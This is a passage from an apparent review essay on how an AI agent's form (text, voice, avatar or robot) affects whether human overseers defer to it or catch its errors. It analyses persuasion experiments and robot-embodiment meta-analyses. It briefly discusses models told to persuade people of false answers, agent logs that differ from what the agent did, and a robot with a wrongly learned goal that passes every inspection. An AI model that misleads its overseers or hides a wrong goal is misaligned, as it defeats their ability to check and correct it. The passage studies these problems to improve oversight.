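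In Experiment 4, some people had another participant as their adviser. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In the last conversation, people advised by the language model rejected 37% of its false answers and 22% of its true ones (d′ about 0.44, c about 0.55). People with human advisers rejected 67% of the false answers and 35% of the true ones (d′ about 0.83, c close to zero). Half of these answers were false, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion (c) is zero. By that standard, people were about as wary of the human advisers as they should have been, but not wary enough of the language model.

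The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, and the human advisers were amateurs who often argued badly. But 94% of the people who talked to the language model guessed that it was an AI, so mistaking it for a person doesn't explain why people deferred to it.

People's stated views of the adviser were sometimes better calibrated than their behaviour. Students in Experiment 2 recognised that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors than the always-right one, yet followed both equally. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still took its final answer 61% of the time. They were also unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them, and an overseer would want to respond differently in each case.

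These are probably high estimates of how far people defer to text. The researchers chose questions that people found hard, and average accuracy without help was 49%, no better than guessing, so it was reasonable to listen to an adviser at first. Participants were not paid for correct answers and were not allowed to look things up. The researchers also told the models, GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, to persuade people, whereas most errors that agents make are unintended.

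### When trust survives an error

People might keep trusting an agent for longer after it starts making mistakes if it has an avatar. In three experiments, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost human*, gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers held up better, especially when uncertainty was greater. The researchers call this trust resilience.

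Whether resilient trust is a benefit depends on how strongly the errors indicate a fault. Suppose an adviser is normally right 90% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that a fault has reduced this to 50%. After one wrong answer, the probability of a fault rises to about 21%, and the technician should expect the next answer to be right about 82% of the time. After three wrong answers in a row, the probability of a fault is about 87%, and the expected reliability is down to 55%. The technician's trust should therefore fall only slightly after the first error, but be nearly gone after three in a row.

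In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, the advice was getting worse, so trust that didn't fall was a poor guide to whether the next answer would be right. That counts against the avatar. But people can also overreact to a machine's mistakes, and if their trust in the plain computer fell too far, the smaller loss of trust in the avatar may have left them closer to the right level. To decide between these possibilities, we would need to compare trust with reliability at each stage, not just compare how much trust each adviser kept.

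The avatar's face may not have been essential either, because the differences between the advisers largely disappeared when they made human-like attempts to repair trust. An apology can be written, so a text-only agent could probably win back trust in much the same way, whether or not it deserved that trust.

People's stated trust in an agent can also differ from how far they follow its advice. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but how far they followed its advice depended on the quality of the advice and not on the agent's appearance. The paper reviews 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, the unease that some almost-human figures cause. Most of them used still images or imagined situations and asked people to report their own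 trust, so they are a poor guide to what an overseer would do.

A thesis, *Do not fear your robot overlords*, comes closer to measuring the errors people fail to catch. People watched a video of a crime, then read a witness statement containing misleading information, supposedly from a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much they trusted it. Disliking an agent's appearance may therefore do little to protect an overseer from its mistakes. Everyone read the statement, though, so the experiments didn't test whether the robot would have misled people more by speaking.

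Adding a face to a voice can slightly lower trust. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten psychology practitioners played a distressed first-year student and talked to an AI that offered support. Each had two conversations with a virtual human and two with a voice alone. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 7.5 for the voice and 7.05 for the virtual human. The practitioners also rated the voice higher for how well it dealt with their concerns, at 8.15 compared with 7.2.

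With only ten people, a gap of less than half a point in trust could easily be due to chance. The two forms also ran on different companies' products, ChatGPT's voice mode and a virtual human from Soul Machines, so the face wasn't the only difference. The study recorded what people thought of the advice but didn't measure whether they would have acted on it. The practitioners' comments may be more useful than the scores. Some liked the virtual human's friendly face, while others found it distracting and felt less pressure with the voice alone. If a face puts pressure on people, it might also make them slower to object, but the study didn't test this because it gave them no errors to object to.

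### One language model on a screen, behind a screen and in a robot

In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) compared text, voice and a robot. Each of the 32 participants did one kind of task with all three: following instructions for making a café drink, haggling over a second-hand item, choosing what to pack for a trip, or writing a story with the agent. In the text version, they typed and read. In the voice version, they talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot hidden behind a black screen. In the robot version, they could see Pepper gesture and move its head. All three used the same version of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations out of date.

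In questionnaires, participants rated their satisfaction and how humanlike, lifelike, likeable and intelligent the agent seemed. The researchers also measured how much participants typed or said, and counted failures, including interruptions, speech transcription errors, and answers that were nonsensical or had no basis in what the participant had said.

The hidden voice produced the most failures, followed by the visible robot and then text. People were more satisfied with text than with the hidden voice, and marginally more satisfied than with the robot. They also gave the text agent longer instructions. The other ratings didn't differ significantly, but with only 32 people, Kim and colleagues could have missed moderate differences.

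Much of this probably reflects the speech technology of the time. The written version needed no speech recognition and couldn't interrupt anyone, so it had fewer ways to fail. Better speech systems should narrow the gap. Comparing the hidden and visible Pepper is more informative, because the voice and software were the same. People could tell from the visible robot's head and arms whether it was thinking or had finished, but found it hard to judge when to speak to the hidden one. This modestly supports the hopeful view of bodies. The robot's movements helped people follow the conversation, which is useful to an overseer who needs to interrupt, but didn't show whether its answers were right.

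Participants noticed some bad answers. One recalled that Pepper had suggested skiing on a baking tray, and felt less of a connection with it afterwards. Another complained that the agent had facts but couldn't tell when they made no sense. Others noticed the agent contradicting itself or changing its recommendations. But Kim and colleagues counted the failures without recording how many each participant noticed, so these remarks can't show which form made errors easiest to spot.

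Pepper's gaze also put some people under pressure. One person who made a drink wanted to "impress the robot, because he is watching me". In the story task, another felt they had to answer the robot right away and reported thinking more when using text. Four people in that task said the robot's presence made them uncomfortable while they tried to think. This could be a serious drawback for an overseer, who often needs a moment to think before deciding whether to step in. However, people liked having the robot with them while making drinks, and several felt it built the rapport they wanted for haggling. Three were less willing to haggle with the text agent over expensive items, and such wariness might be useful in an overseer.

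### A robot head and a smart speaker in an emergency

*Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant with and without a face in a task that looks much more like supervision. The study put 31 people, nearly all students, in charge of two drones and two wheeled robots during a simulated fire on an offshore energy platform. Participants gave their orders through the assistant, which reported events and asked which robot to send. Each person used it both as a Google Home smart speaker and as a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face that looked at the person when it spoke and at the display when the other robots were moving.

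In both cases the voice was the same and a hidden person chose the replies from a prepared list. This kept the wording fairly constant, which is hard to do with a live language model.

| | Robot head | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.07 | 4.15 |
| People who would trust it more in an emergency | 17 | 7 |
| Median seconds to choose a robot | 4.4 | 5.0 |
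| Median share of time spent looking at it in the first phase | 7.8% | 0.6% |

The trust scores were almost identical. But when Robb and colleagues asked people at the end which go-between they would trust more in an emergency, 17 chose the robot head, 7 the speaker and 7 neither. The published test (p = 0.04) shows that the three answers weren't equally common. Directly comparing the robot head with the speaker among the 24 who chose one of them gives p = 0.06. A preference for the robot head is plausible, but the evidence for it isn't strong, and the answers may reflect pressure to pick one after rating the two about the same.

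People also chose a robot about 0.6 seconds sooner when the robot head asked them. Robb and colleagues consider this an improvement, and in a fire it might be. But people may equally have felt the pressure that Kim and colleagues' participants described, and answered quickly because a face was waiting. The form of the go-between had no significant effect on whether people put out the fire in time, so there is no sign that the faster choices were worse. However, choosing which drone to send is routine. A fairer test of oversight would have the go-between occasionally recommend the wrong drone, and would measure how often people accepted it.

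People also looked at the robot head for about 5% to 8% of the time, depending on the phase, but hardly ever at the speaker. Four people called the robot's face distracting, while two said it helped them concentrate on the task. With the robot head, people spent slightly less time looking away from both the display and the go-between. The extra glances may have been an acceptable trade-off for keeping people involved, at least in sessions of about four minutes.

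In a much larger comparison of a speaker and a robot, *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) found that neither the assistant's body nor its voice significantly changed how much people trusted it, though both affected how humanlike it seemed. The 785 participants watched a three-minute video in which a travel assistant called Otto helped someone plan a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot and had one of four voices, including an ordinary synthetic voice, a deliberately robotic one and a recording of a real person.

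With nearly 400 people for each body, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of just 0.2 standard deviations, so it is much stronger evidence than most null results in the field. However, participants watched someone else's conversation, in which Otto made no mistakes. They might have reacted differently to a wrong booking from a robot than to one from a speaker. The result is consistent with the drone task, where a humanoid was at most slightly more persuasive than a box that printed its advice.

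### Checking text and checking speech

To check an instruction, an overseer has to keep its exact wording in mind, find something to compare it with and decide whether the two agree. Keeping track of the wording takes almost no effort when the instruction is written. If the agent at the water works writes "open the drain valve on line 6", the technician can look at the work order, see "line 5" and look back at the message. If the agent speaks, the technician has to remember the number while finding the work order. The technician can ask the agent to repeat itself, but a language model may phrase the answer differently the second time, and may even correct the mistake without mentioning it.

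A reader can also skip the pleasantries and slow down at the valve number, while a listener can't control the pace. One person who used Pepper to plan a trip had to wait for it to finish before asking again, and couldn't remember afterwards what it had said. Kim and colleagues report that people valued the text agent's log, which they could consult when making their final choice. These reports agree with the health interviews described earlier, in which people remembered less of what a robot told them when it was in the room.

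Text is also easier to search and quote. A supervisor can find every message that mentions line 6 in a few seconds, or send the exact sentence to a colleague who knows the pipes. With recorded speech, someone has to listen to the recording or rely on a transcript, which may contain recognition errors. Small errors in numbers are the easiest to miss and matter most here.

Sources are also easier to check in text than in speech. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice when AI advisers make things up. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they made checking easier. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. A spoken citation is much less useful than a written one, since a listener can't click on it and may not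 catch the name of the document, but a fluent explanation is nearly as persuasive when spoken.

People who receive text won't necessarily check it. Jones and colleagues' participants could see the whole conversation and still followed an adviser that was always wrong. They weren't allowed to look up the answers, so they had nothing to compare the advice with, and the conversations in Experiment 1 took little more than a minute on average. Text helps most when the overseer has an independent source to check it against, such as a work order or a pressure gauge, and a reason to use that source.

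Speech has an advantage when people's hands or eyes are busy. People making drinks with Kim and colleagues' agents could ask Pepper a question aloud while they worked, but had to stop to type one. A technician who needs to watch a gauge may be safer listening to instructions than reading them on a tablet. For such jobs, it makes sense for the agent to speak and also keep its words on a screen.

*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compares a written and an avatar version of an assistant that explains privacy policies in virtual reality. The avatar often got people interested, and some trusted it more, but there was a trade-off between engagement and understanding. The paper similarly suggests giving the avatar a transcript and letting people switch between the avatar and the written version. The hospital avatar in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*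 (Boumans, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) already shows its questions and answers at the bottom of the screen. It is still unclear whether people read such a transcript closely enough to catch a mistake.

### Few experiments count the errors people notice

Boumans and colleagues had 165 people watch videos of their avatar and rate their trust in it on a scale from 0 to 6. They gave it 3.9 when imagining themselves as a patient and 4.3 when imagining themselves as a patient's relative. The study had no text or voice version for comparison and no wrong medical advice to spot, so we can learn very little about oversight from these ratings. Other recent work on avatars has similar gaps. Wen and colleagues compared two forms but planted no errors, and the privacy study did not check whether the assistant's answers were correct.

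Research on errors in written advice has the opposite problem. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of features such as warnings, highlighted passages and expressions of uncertainty, but they don't list any as comparing text with a voice, an avatar or a robot. They also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and report that nearly every study measures reliance while few measure doubt or checking directly. One of the studies, by Pak and colleagues, mixed invented answers with correct ones and calculated both sensitivity and the tendency to accept answers. A comparison of forms needs the same design, but this study varied the chatbot's politeness rather than its body.

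Very few experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, could show whether people notice more of an agent's errors in one form than in another. Equipment is no longer much of an obstacle. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that uses the sound from a commercial voice assistant to drive an avatar. Researchers can show or hide the avatar without changing the voice or the answers. According to the paper, the effect of adding a visible body to a voice still needs testing.

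However, a commercial assistant would give each participant different answers, and researchers couldn't decide in advance which would be wrong. Jones and colleagues avoided this by telling their model which answer to defend. Researchers could record a set of such answers, some true and some false, and use them for every form of the agent.

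## What pooled studies of robots and their on-screen versions find

Most experiments on robots' bodies are too small to detect a modest effect, but a review can combine many of them. A 2015 review of 33 experiments concluded that robots in the room were more persuasive and made a better impression than robots on a screen. Two meta-analyses from 2025, which averaged effect sizes, found no significant difference between physical and on-screen robots in how people perceived them or how willing people were to accept them. These newer results contradict the 2015 review less than they appear to, because they are imprecise and don't cover persuasion. None of the pooled results shows how many of a robot's errors people caught.

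### Counting results for and against

In *The benefit of being physically present*, Li (2015) looked at the direction of the results in the 33 experiments. People found robots in the room more persuasive, and saw them more positively, than animated characters or robots on video. They also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. Because they responded in much the same way to a robot on video and an animated character, Li attributed the benefit to the robot being in the room rather than to its having a physical body.

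If Li is right, we should expect overseers to defer no more to a robot they watch through a camera than to a drawn character. There are exceptions, such as the health interviews by Powers and colleagues, in which people confided less in a robot on video than in a drawn character on the same screen.

The evidence for an effect of physical presence alone is also more limited than the total of 33 experiments suggests. Mara and colleagues pointed out that only four compared a humanoid in the room with a video of one, and that few of the comparisons with animated characters kept everything else the same. They found a similar problem in the later review by Deng and colleagues, which covered 65 experiments. Only six of the publications compared a live robot with a video of the same robot, and in two of those the video did better.

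Deng and colleagues also classed 41 of the 65 experiments as wholly favourable to the physical robot, ten as mostly favourable, ten as neutral and four as mostly or wholly unfavourable. Counting results this way gives a tiny difference the same weight as a huge one. If being in the room raised people's ratings of a robot by a tenth of a standard deviation, hardly anyone would notice. Yet with 30 people in each group, the robot in the room would still get the higher average rating about 65% of the time, or in 21 or 22 of 33 experiments.

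Selective publication can bias the count further. Of the 65 experiments, 24 had fewer than 30 participants. With 15 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If researchers publish significant results more readily than null ones, the small experiments that are published will mostly report large effects, whatever the true effect is. A reviewer who counts only significant results as wins can make the opposite mistake, because many small experiments would miss a moderate effect and be counted as draws.

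### Averaging the sizes of the effects

A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems by converting each result to an effect size, a measure on a common scale, and giving larger studies more weight in the average. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) found 77 publications that compared a robot in the room with a virtual robot of the same type, shown on a screen or in virtual reality. They analysed how humanlike the robot seemed, its social presence (the sense of dealing with a real social being) and how engaged people were.

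Twelve studies had usable data on human-likeness, twelve on social presence and ten on engagement. The researchers add these up to 34 studies, but an experiment that measured two of the outcomes would be counted twice. They then removed a few outliers, including the experiment by Powers and colleagues in the analysis of human-likeness, but this didn't significantly change the results.

They also corrected for unreliable measures. If the answers to a questionnaire's questions don't correlate well with one another, the scores are noisy, and a real relationship looks weaker than it is. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, so a correlation of 0.20 on a scale with a reliability of 0.70 becomes about 0.24. It also enlarges the margin of error by the same proportion, so it can't make a nonsignificant result significant.

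Esterwood and colleagues report correlations, which the table shows converted to standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size. A positive number means the robot in the room scored higher. This assumes that a negative correlation in the paper means the virtual robot scored lower, as the labels in its tables suggest.

| | Studies | Participants | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
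|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 11 | 642 | 0.03 | −0.31 to 0.36 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | 0.24 | −0.32 to 0.90 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.90 | 75% |

None of the differences is significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are viable alternatives to physical ones in research. This conclusion is fairly reasonable for human-likeness, because the interval excludes an average difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation. It is much less justified for the other two outcomes. The data are compatible with no difference in engagement, but also with a very large difference of 0.9 standard deviations. The best estimate for engagement, 0.39, is about the size of effect that Brysbaert suggests psychologists should plan their experiments to detect.

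A non-significant average means only that chance could plausibly have produced the observed difference. To show that two kinds of robot are equivalent, researchers would have to decide which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. The results for social presence and engagement would fail any sensible version of this test. Their averages are also in the same direction as Li's count, so the meta-analysis mostly shows that the evidence for an advantage was weaker than the count implied.

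The second meta-analysis, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* (2025), gives a more precise estimate, for acceptance. Across 30 studies with 1,944 participants, the average effect is 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. The abstract labels this number r², but a squared correlation can't be negative, so it must be an ordinary correlation, equivalent to about 0.14 standard deviations. The interval excludes an average difference in acceptance of more than about a third of a standard deviation in favour of either physical or on-screen robots.

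The components of acceptance included trust, attitudes, enjoyment, anxiety, intention to use the robot and actual use, and none showed a significant difference. Their averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, so the average for trust was at most about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. Its margin of error is probably wider than the one for acceptance overall, since not every study will have measured trust. This is decent evidence that people don't generally trust a robot much more or less because it is in the room, but it doesn't show whether their trust was justified.

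### Large differences between studies

The last column of the table matters as much as the averages. I² is the share of the variation between studies' results that goes beyond what chance would produce, and it comes from a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each study's result lies from the average. If the studies differed only by chance, Q would be about one less than the number of studies. For human-likeness, that would be 10, but Q was 28.1, so I² is (28.1 − 10) ÷ 28.1, or 64%. (For the other two outcomes, the text of the paper gives Q values of 3.87 and 3.2, which must have misplaced decimal points, since only 38.7 and 32 would produce the published percentages.)

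The effects vary so much that the average is little help to an engineer choosing an interface for a particular plant. For social presence, the correlations had a variance of 0.12. If 79% of that variance reflects real differences between settings, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.31, compared with an average effect of only 0.12. The robot in the room would then have more social presence in about two-thirds of settings, and the virtual robot would have more in the other third.

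It isn't clear what makes the difference. Esterwood and colleagues compared screens with virtual reality and concluded that the type of display was unlikely to matter. But for social presence, robots in the room scored about half a standard deviation higher than robots on screens and no higher than robots in virtual reality. Only four studies used virtual reality, so the interval for that comparison runs from −1 to 1, which is too wide to show whether the two displays differ. The acceptance meta-analysis also tested the field of application, the person's role and whether the measures were objective, but found no explanation.

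An experiment by Mara and colleagues suggests that the type of display affects how close a robot feels. They randomly assigned 120 people to watch a four-minute conversation between an actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid, in one of four ways. On a seven-point scale of immediacy, which asked, for example, whether Roboy seemed within reach, the average was 4.9 for people who watched live, 4.5 in virtual reality, 3.9 on 3D video and 3.4 on ordinary video. The gap between live and ordinary video is about one standard deviation. But how people watched made no significant difference to how likeable or eerie they found Roboy, or whether they would want to buy one.

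So a robot can feel much closer to people without their judging it very differently. This fits the pooled results, in which social presence tends to favour the physical robot more than human-likeness does. However, the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects, and its participants only watched the conversation between Roboy and the actor. During that conversation, Roboy failed to understand a question about ordering a motor, which the actor then reworded as a request for a web search. It would have been useful to ask people how much this failure bothered them in each version, but the questionnaire covered only their general impressions.

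### What people report and what they do

Esterwood and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch on human-likeness in robots. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021) found no significant difference between physical and virtual robots in the effects of human-likeness. *Embodiment matters in social HRI research* (2023) separated objective measures from subjective ones and found that physical robots had stronger effects than virtual ones on the objective measures but not on what people reported.

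This split matters for oversight because oversight depends on what people do. If a robot's presence mostly changes behaviour, a meta-analysis based largely on questionnaires will miss the effect. In the meta-analysis by Esterwood and colleagues, all the studies of human-likeness and all but one of the studies of social presence used subjective measures.

Esterwood and colleagues say their results contradict the second meta-analysis, because they found no significant effect on objective measures of engagement, such as gaze or time spent with the robot. But they had only five such studies, which on average favoured the robot in the room by about 0.35 standard deviations. The interval, from −0.5 to 1.5, is too wide to contradict the second meta-analysis. However, they used only studies that tested both kinds of robot, which avoids the differences in tasks and participants that can affect comparisons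 between separate studies. The split between what people report and how they behave is therefore plausible but not well established.

### Virtual robots as stand-ins

Researchers often use virtual robots because they are cheaper and safer than real ones. *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) tested whether results from virtual robots carry over to real ones, using tours of a small art gallery. An armless wheeled robot guided people around five paintings and told them about each one for as long as they wanted to listen. Ten people took the tour in a real room, ten in virtual reality and ten on a screen, where they moved with a gamepad.

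| | Real room | Virtual reality | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (0–100) | 83.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| Reported engagement (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Distance from the robot on the way to the first painting (metres) | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

Neither trust nor engagement differed significantly, and Plomin and colleagues concluded that both kinds of simulation are suitable for research if one allows for their peculiarities. But with only ten people per group, the evidence for this conclusion is weak. The difference in trust could be anything from about 8 points in favour of the screen to 12 in favour of the real room. The gap in engagement wasn't significant even though, at about 0.6 standard deviations, it was larger than the average in the meta-analysis. An experiment of this size is likely to detect a difference only if it is around 1.3 standard deviations or more.

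The distances did differ, but some people in the screen group wandered about because they were struggling with the gamepad. Those who had never used one stayed 2.2 metres from the robot on average, compared with 1.6 metres for the others. By the last painting, the groups were within about 12 centimetres of one another, presumably because everyone had learned the controls. Plomin and colleagues treated distance as a behavioural sign of trust, but it also depended on how well people could steer, so the screen group's two metres may not mean that people are warier of a robot on a screen. Bainbridge and colleagues found the opposite in their book experiment, where people kept further from the robot when it was in the room. The package inspection experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues had a similar measurement problem, since its screen and headset versions recorded use of the scanner differently.

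Results in virtual reality were closer to those in the real room, but they weren't identical either. Plomin and colleagues wanted to show that the two did not differ, so they set a lenient threshold for declaring a difference (p below 0.20). On the walk to the first painting, people in virtual reality stayed 24 centimetres further from the robot than people in the real room did (p = 0.057), which counts as a difference under that threshold.

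In experiments with robot arms, people have also rated physical arms and their virtual copies much the same but taken longer over tasks with the physical ones, which suggests that similar ratings don't guarantee similar behaviour. A few extra seconds could decide whether an overseer reaches the stop button in time, and a simulation that makes the work easier may also leave them more attention for checking.

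A physical task can even make people trust an agent less. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares a physical repair task with an earlier online version that used the same AI system. In the physical version, people had to handle wires, remember spoken instructions and check whether a lamp was lit. They found the system about as helpful as the online group had, but rated its trustworthiness and competence lower, at an average of 4.9 compared with 5.7 online (p = 0.037). Its social presence was also lower, at 4.1 compared with 5.6, although Li's review and common sense both give reason to expect it to be higher.

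The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, so the groups may have differed from the start. The physical task was also harder, and people needed nearly 20 conversational turns on average instead of about 11, though that difference could be due to chance. People doing the physical task may have trusted the system less because they could see a real lamp stay dark when its advice failed. If so, their lower rating could reflect better-calibrated trust, and the online version would have overstated how much people trust the system when they can see whether its advice works.

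*Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a newer paper in *Science Robotics* by Esterwood, Lionel Robert and two colleagues. They now argue that researchers should ask when, where and for whom virtual robots are valid stand-ins, instead of whether they are. A physical robot may be essential for studying handovers, movement through a shared space or physical risk. A virtual one may be enough for studying how people respond to speech, social signals or persuasion, although Robert adds that nobody really knows yet.

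The advice about physical risk is sensible, because nobody can learn from a video how readily a technician would step towards a moving arm to stop it. Persuasion is a more doubtful case, because Li found an advantage for robots in the room and neither of the 2025 meta-analyses re-examined it. A researcher who studied deference using only virtual robots would be assuming that physical presence doesn't increase it.

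### Persuasion as a benefit, and errors left out

Esterwood and colleagues sorted the outcomes in the 77 publications they reviewed into 16 groups and analysed three: human-likeness, social presence and engagement. These were a natural choice for testing the embodiment hypothesis, but none measures whether people notice a robot's mistakes. Any data on that would be in the other 13 groups. The components of acceptance in the second meta-analysis, such as enjoyment and intention to use the robot, don't measure whether people notice mistakes either.

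The older reviews covered performance as well as impressions. Deng and colleagues list 37 experiments in which people performed better with the physical robot, 12 with no clear difference and 3 in which they performed worse. Their performance measures include how much people remembered, how many things they identified correctly and how many errors they made. But these are mainly people's own errors at a task, such as a game or a set of exercises, and someone can do a task better with help from a good robot and still not notice when it gives a bad instruction.

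Some results that these reviews count as successes would worry an overseer. Deng and colleagues cite the experiment in which people put books in the bin as support for physical robots, because more people complied when the robot was in the room. Li also lists persuasiveness among the benefits of presence. That is reasonable for a robot that coaches people through physiotherapy. But at the water works, a robot that is more persuasive about line 5 will also be more persuasive about line 6, unless the technician can tell the two instructions apart.

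A pooled compliance rate can't show whether a robot's presence led people to follow more good instructions or more bad ones. Suppose a robot gives a technician 80 good instructions and 20 bad ones, and its presence raises overall compliance from 78% to 85%. The technician may have followed seven more good instructions, which would be an improvement, or seven more bad ones, which would be dangerous. A reviewer could tell these apart only if the original experiments had included both kinds of instruction and reported results for each.

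How much people like a robot also can't be used to measure how well they detect errors. In the health interviews, people had a better opinion of the robot in the room than of the on-screen version but remembered less, so a review that recorded only one of these results would give a misleading picture.

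## Spotting a robot's mistakes from its movements

The pooled studies provide little evidence on whether people notice a robot's errors, but there is good reason to think a moving body should help. People can watch a robot work, and its movements can show where it is heading before it gets there. In experiments, people identified a robot's target sooner when it moved in a way that made the target obvious. But the watcher still has to know whether it is the right target, and some serious errors don't change the robot's movements at all. Research on detecting robots' failures has mostly tested detection software, so it is unclear how many of these errors people would catch.

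If someone wires the text-only agent at the water works to a valve motor, it can open the wrong valve almost instantly, and the technician may not find out until the pressure changes. A robot has to go to line 6, raise its arm and turn the handle, which takes several seconds and is visible to anyone nearby. The handle also stays in its new position. A written log lasts too, but it may contain only what the agent reported, which can differ from what it did.

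These advantages come from movement and don't depend on the robot looking human or being in the same room as the observer. A driverless forklift offers them, while a humanoid that only talks and gestures offers almost none. Someone watching the forklift through a camera still gets most of them.

### Legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what a watcher who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if a watcher who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People write carefully so that others can read it, but readers wouldn't expect such careful writing in a diary.

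An overseer mostly needs legibility, because the overseer is trying to work out what the robot is about to do. The researchers' model assumes that a watcher expects the robot to move efficiently and judges each possible goal by how wasteful the path so far would be if that were the goal:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

Here S is the hand's starting point, Q is where it is now, and C(S→Q) is the cost of the path between them. V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching goal G from Q and from S. The part in square brackets is therefore the extra cost of going to G by this route. P(G) is how likely the watcher thought G was before the robot moved.

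Suppose two cups stand 30 centimetres apart on the far side of a table, 60 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. Suppose also that the model penalises paths by length, with one unit for every 5 centimetres of detour. If the hand goes straight for the cup, a third of the way across the table it is only about 3.5 centimetres closer to the right cup than to the left one, and the model gives the right cup a probability of 67%. If the hand first veers right, so that it is directly in line with the right cup by that point, the whole path is only about 3 centimetres longer, but the hand is 10 centimetres closer to the right cup than to the left one and the probability rises to 88%.

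On the straight path, the probability doesn't reach 88% until the hand has gone about 62% of the way. If the straight reach takes three seconds and the hand moves at a constant speed, a watcher who waits for that much certainty has 1.1 seconds left to stop it, compared with 1.9 seconds on the legible path.

A planner can find such paths automatically by scoring each one on the probability the model gives to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement with more weight on the early part. It then adjusts the path gradually to raise the score. The result looks much like the exaggeration animators use, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate.

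Too much exaggeration produces absurd paths. A hand that swung several metres to the right would give the right-hand cup a probability of over 99%, but a person would probably conclude that the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how inefficient a path could be, and tested seven limits with 297 people online. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which one. Only correct answers scored points, and earlier ones scored more. Moderately exaggerated paths scored significantly higher than the direct path, but beyond a certain point more exaggeration didn't help.

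This is good evidence that movement can tell people where something is going, though it came from a dot on a screen rather than a robot. In the doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested people working alongside a physical robot. Predictable and legible motion seemed to improve their performance and raised their trust and comfort.

At the water works, legible motion would help the technician see sooner that the robot was reaching for line 6, but the technician would still have to know that the job was on line 5. The experiment didn't test whether people would catch a wrong goal, because the dot was always going to a legitimate one. Legibility also depends on where the watcher stands, since a sideways curve that is obvious from the front may be hard to see from the side.

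### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

A legibility planner must be given the robot's goal before it can make that goal obvious. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movement, without a separate step in which software chooses a goal and plans a path to it.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) explains how these models work. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, add a component that outputs movements, and train it on a large collection of robot recordings. At each step, the model receives the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, such as the position of its arm. It turns these inputs into long lists of numbers, called internal features, and turns those into a short series of movements. Each movement might specify how far to shift and turn the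 gripper, and whether to open or close it. The robot carries out the first few movements, then the model receives new images and repeats the process.

The model doesn't have to state in this loop that it is going for the valve on line 5. An overseer can infer its target only from what the arm does or from software that reads the model's internal features. These models need watching because they often fail. Gu and colleagues report success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks, but only 30–60% on unfamiliar ones without further training.

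### Errors that show and errors that don't

How easily a watcher can spot a failure depends on what went wrong:

| What goes wrong | Example | When a watcher could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | The robot drops a box | At once |
| Distance or force | It lets go of a cup too far above the shelf | During the movement, if the gap is visible |
| Contact | It stops a peg just short of its hole | Perhaps only on close inspection |
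| Target | It picks up a can when someone asked for milk | Once the arm is clearly heading for the can, if the watcher knows the request |
| Plan | It does the first half of a job and stops | At the end, or when it skips a step |
| Information | It treats a pressurised line as drained | Perhaps only when water sprays out |
| Goal | It has learned to open the valve with the blue handle, not the one on line 5 | Only when the blue handle is on another line |

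The mistakes in the last two rows are the hardest for an overseer to spot. A robot reaches just as smoothly when its information is wrong, and one that has learned the wrong goal will pass every inspection as long as line 5 has the blue handle.

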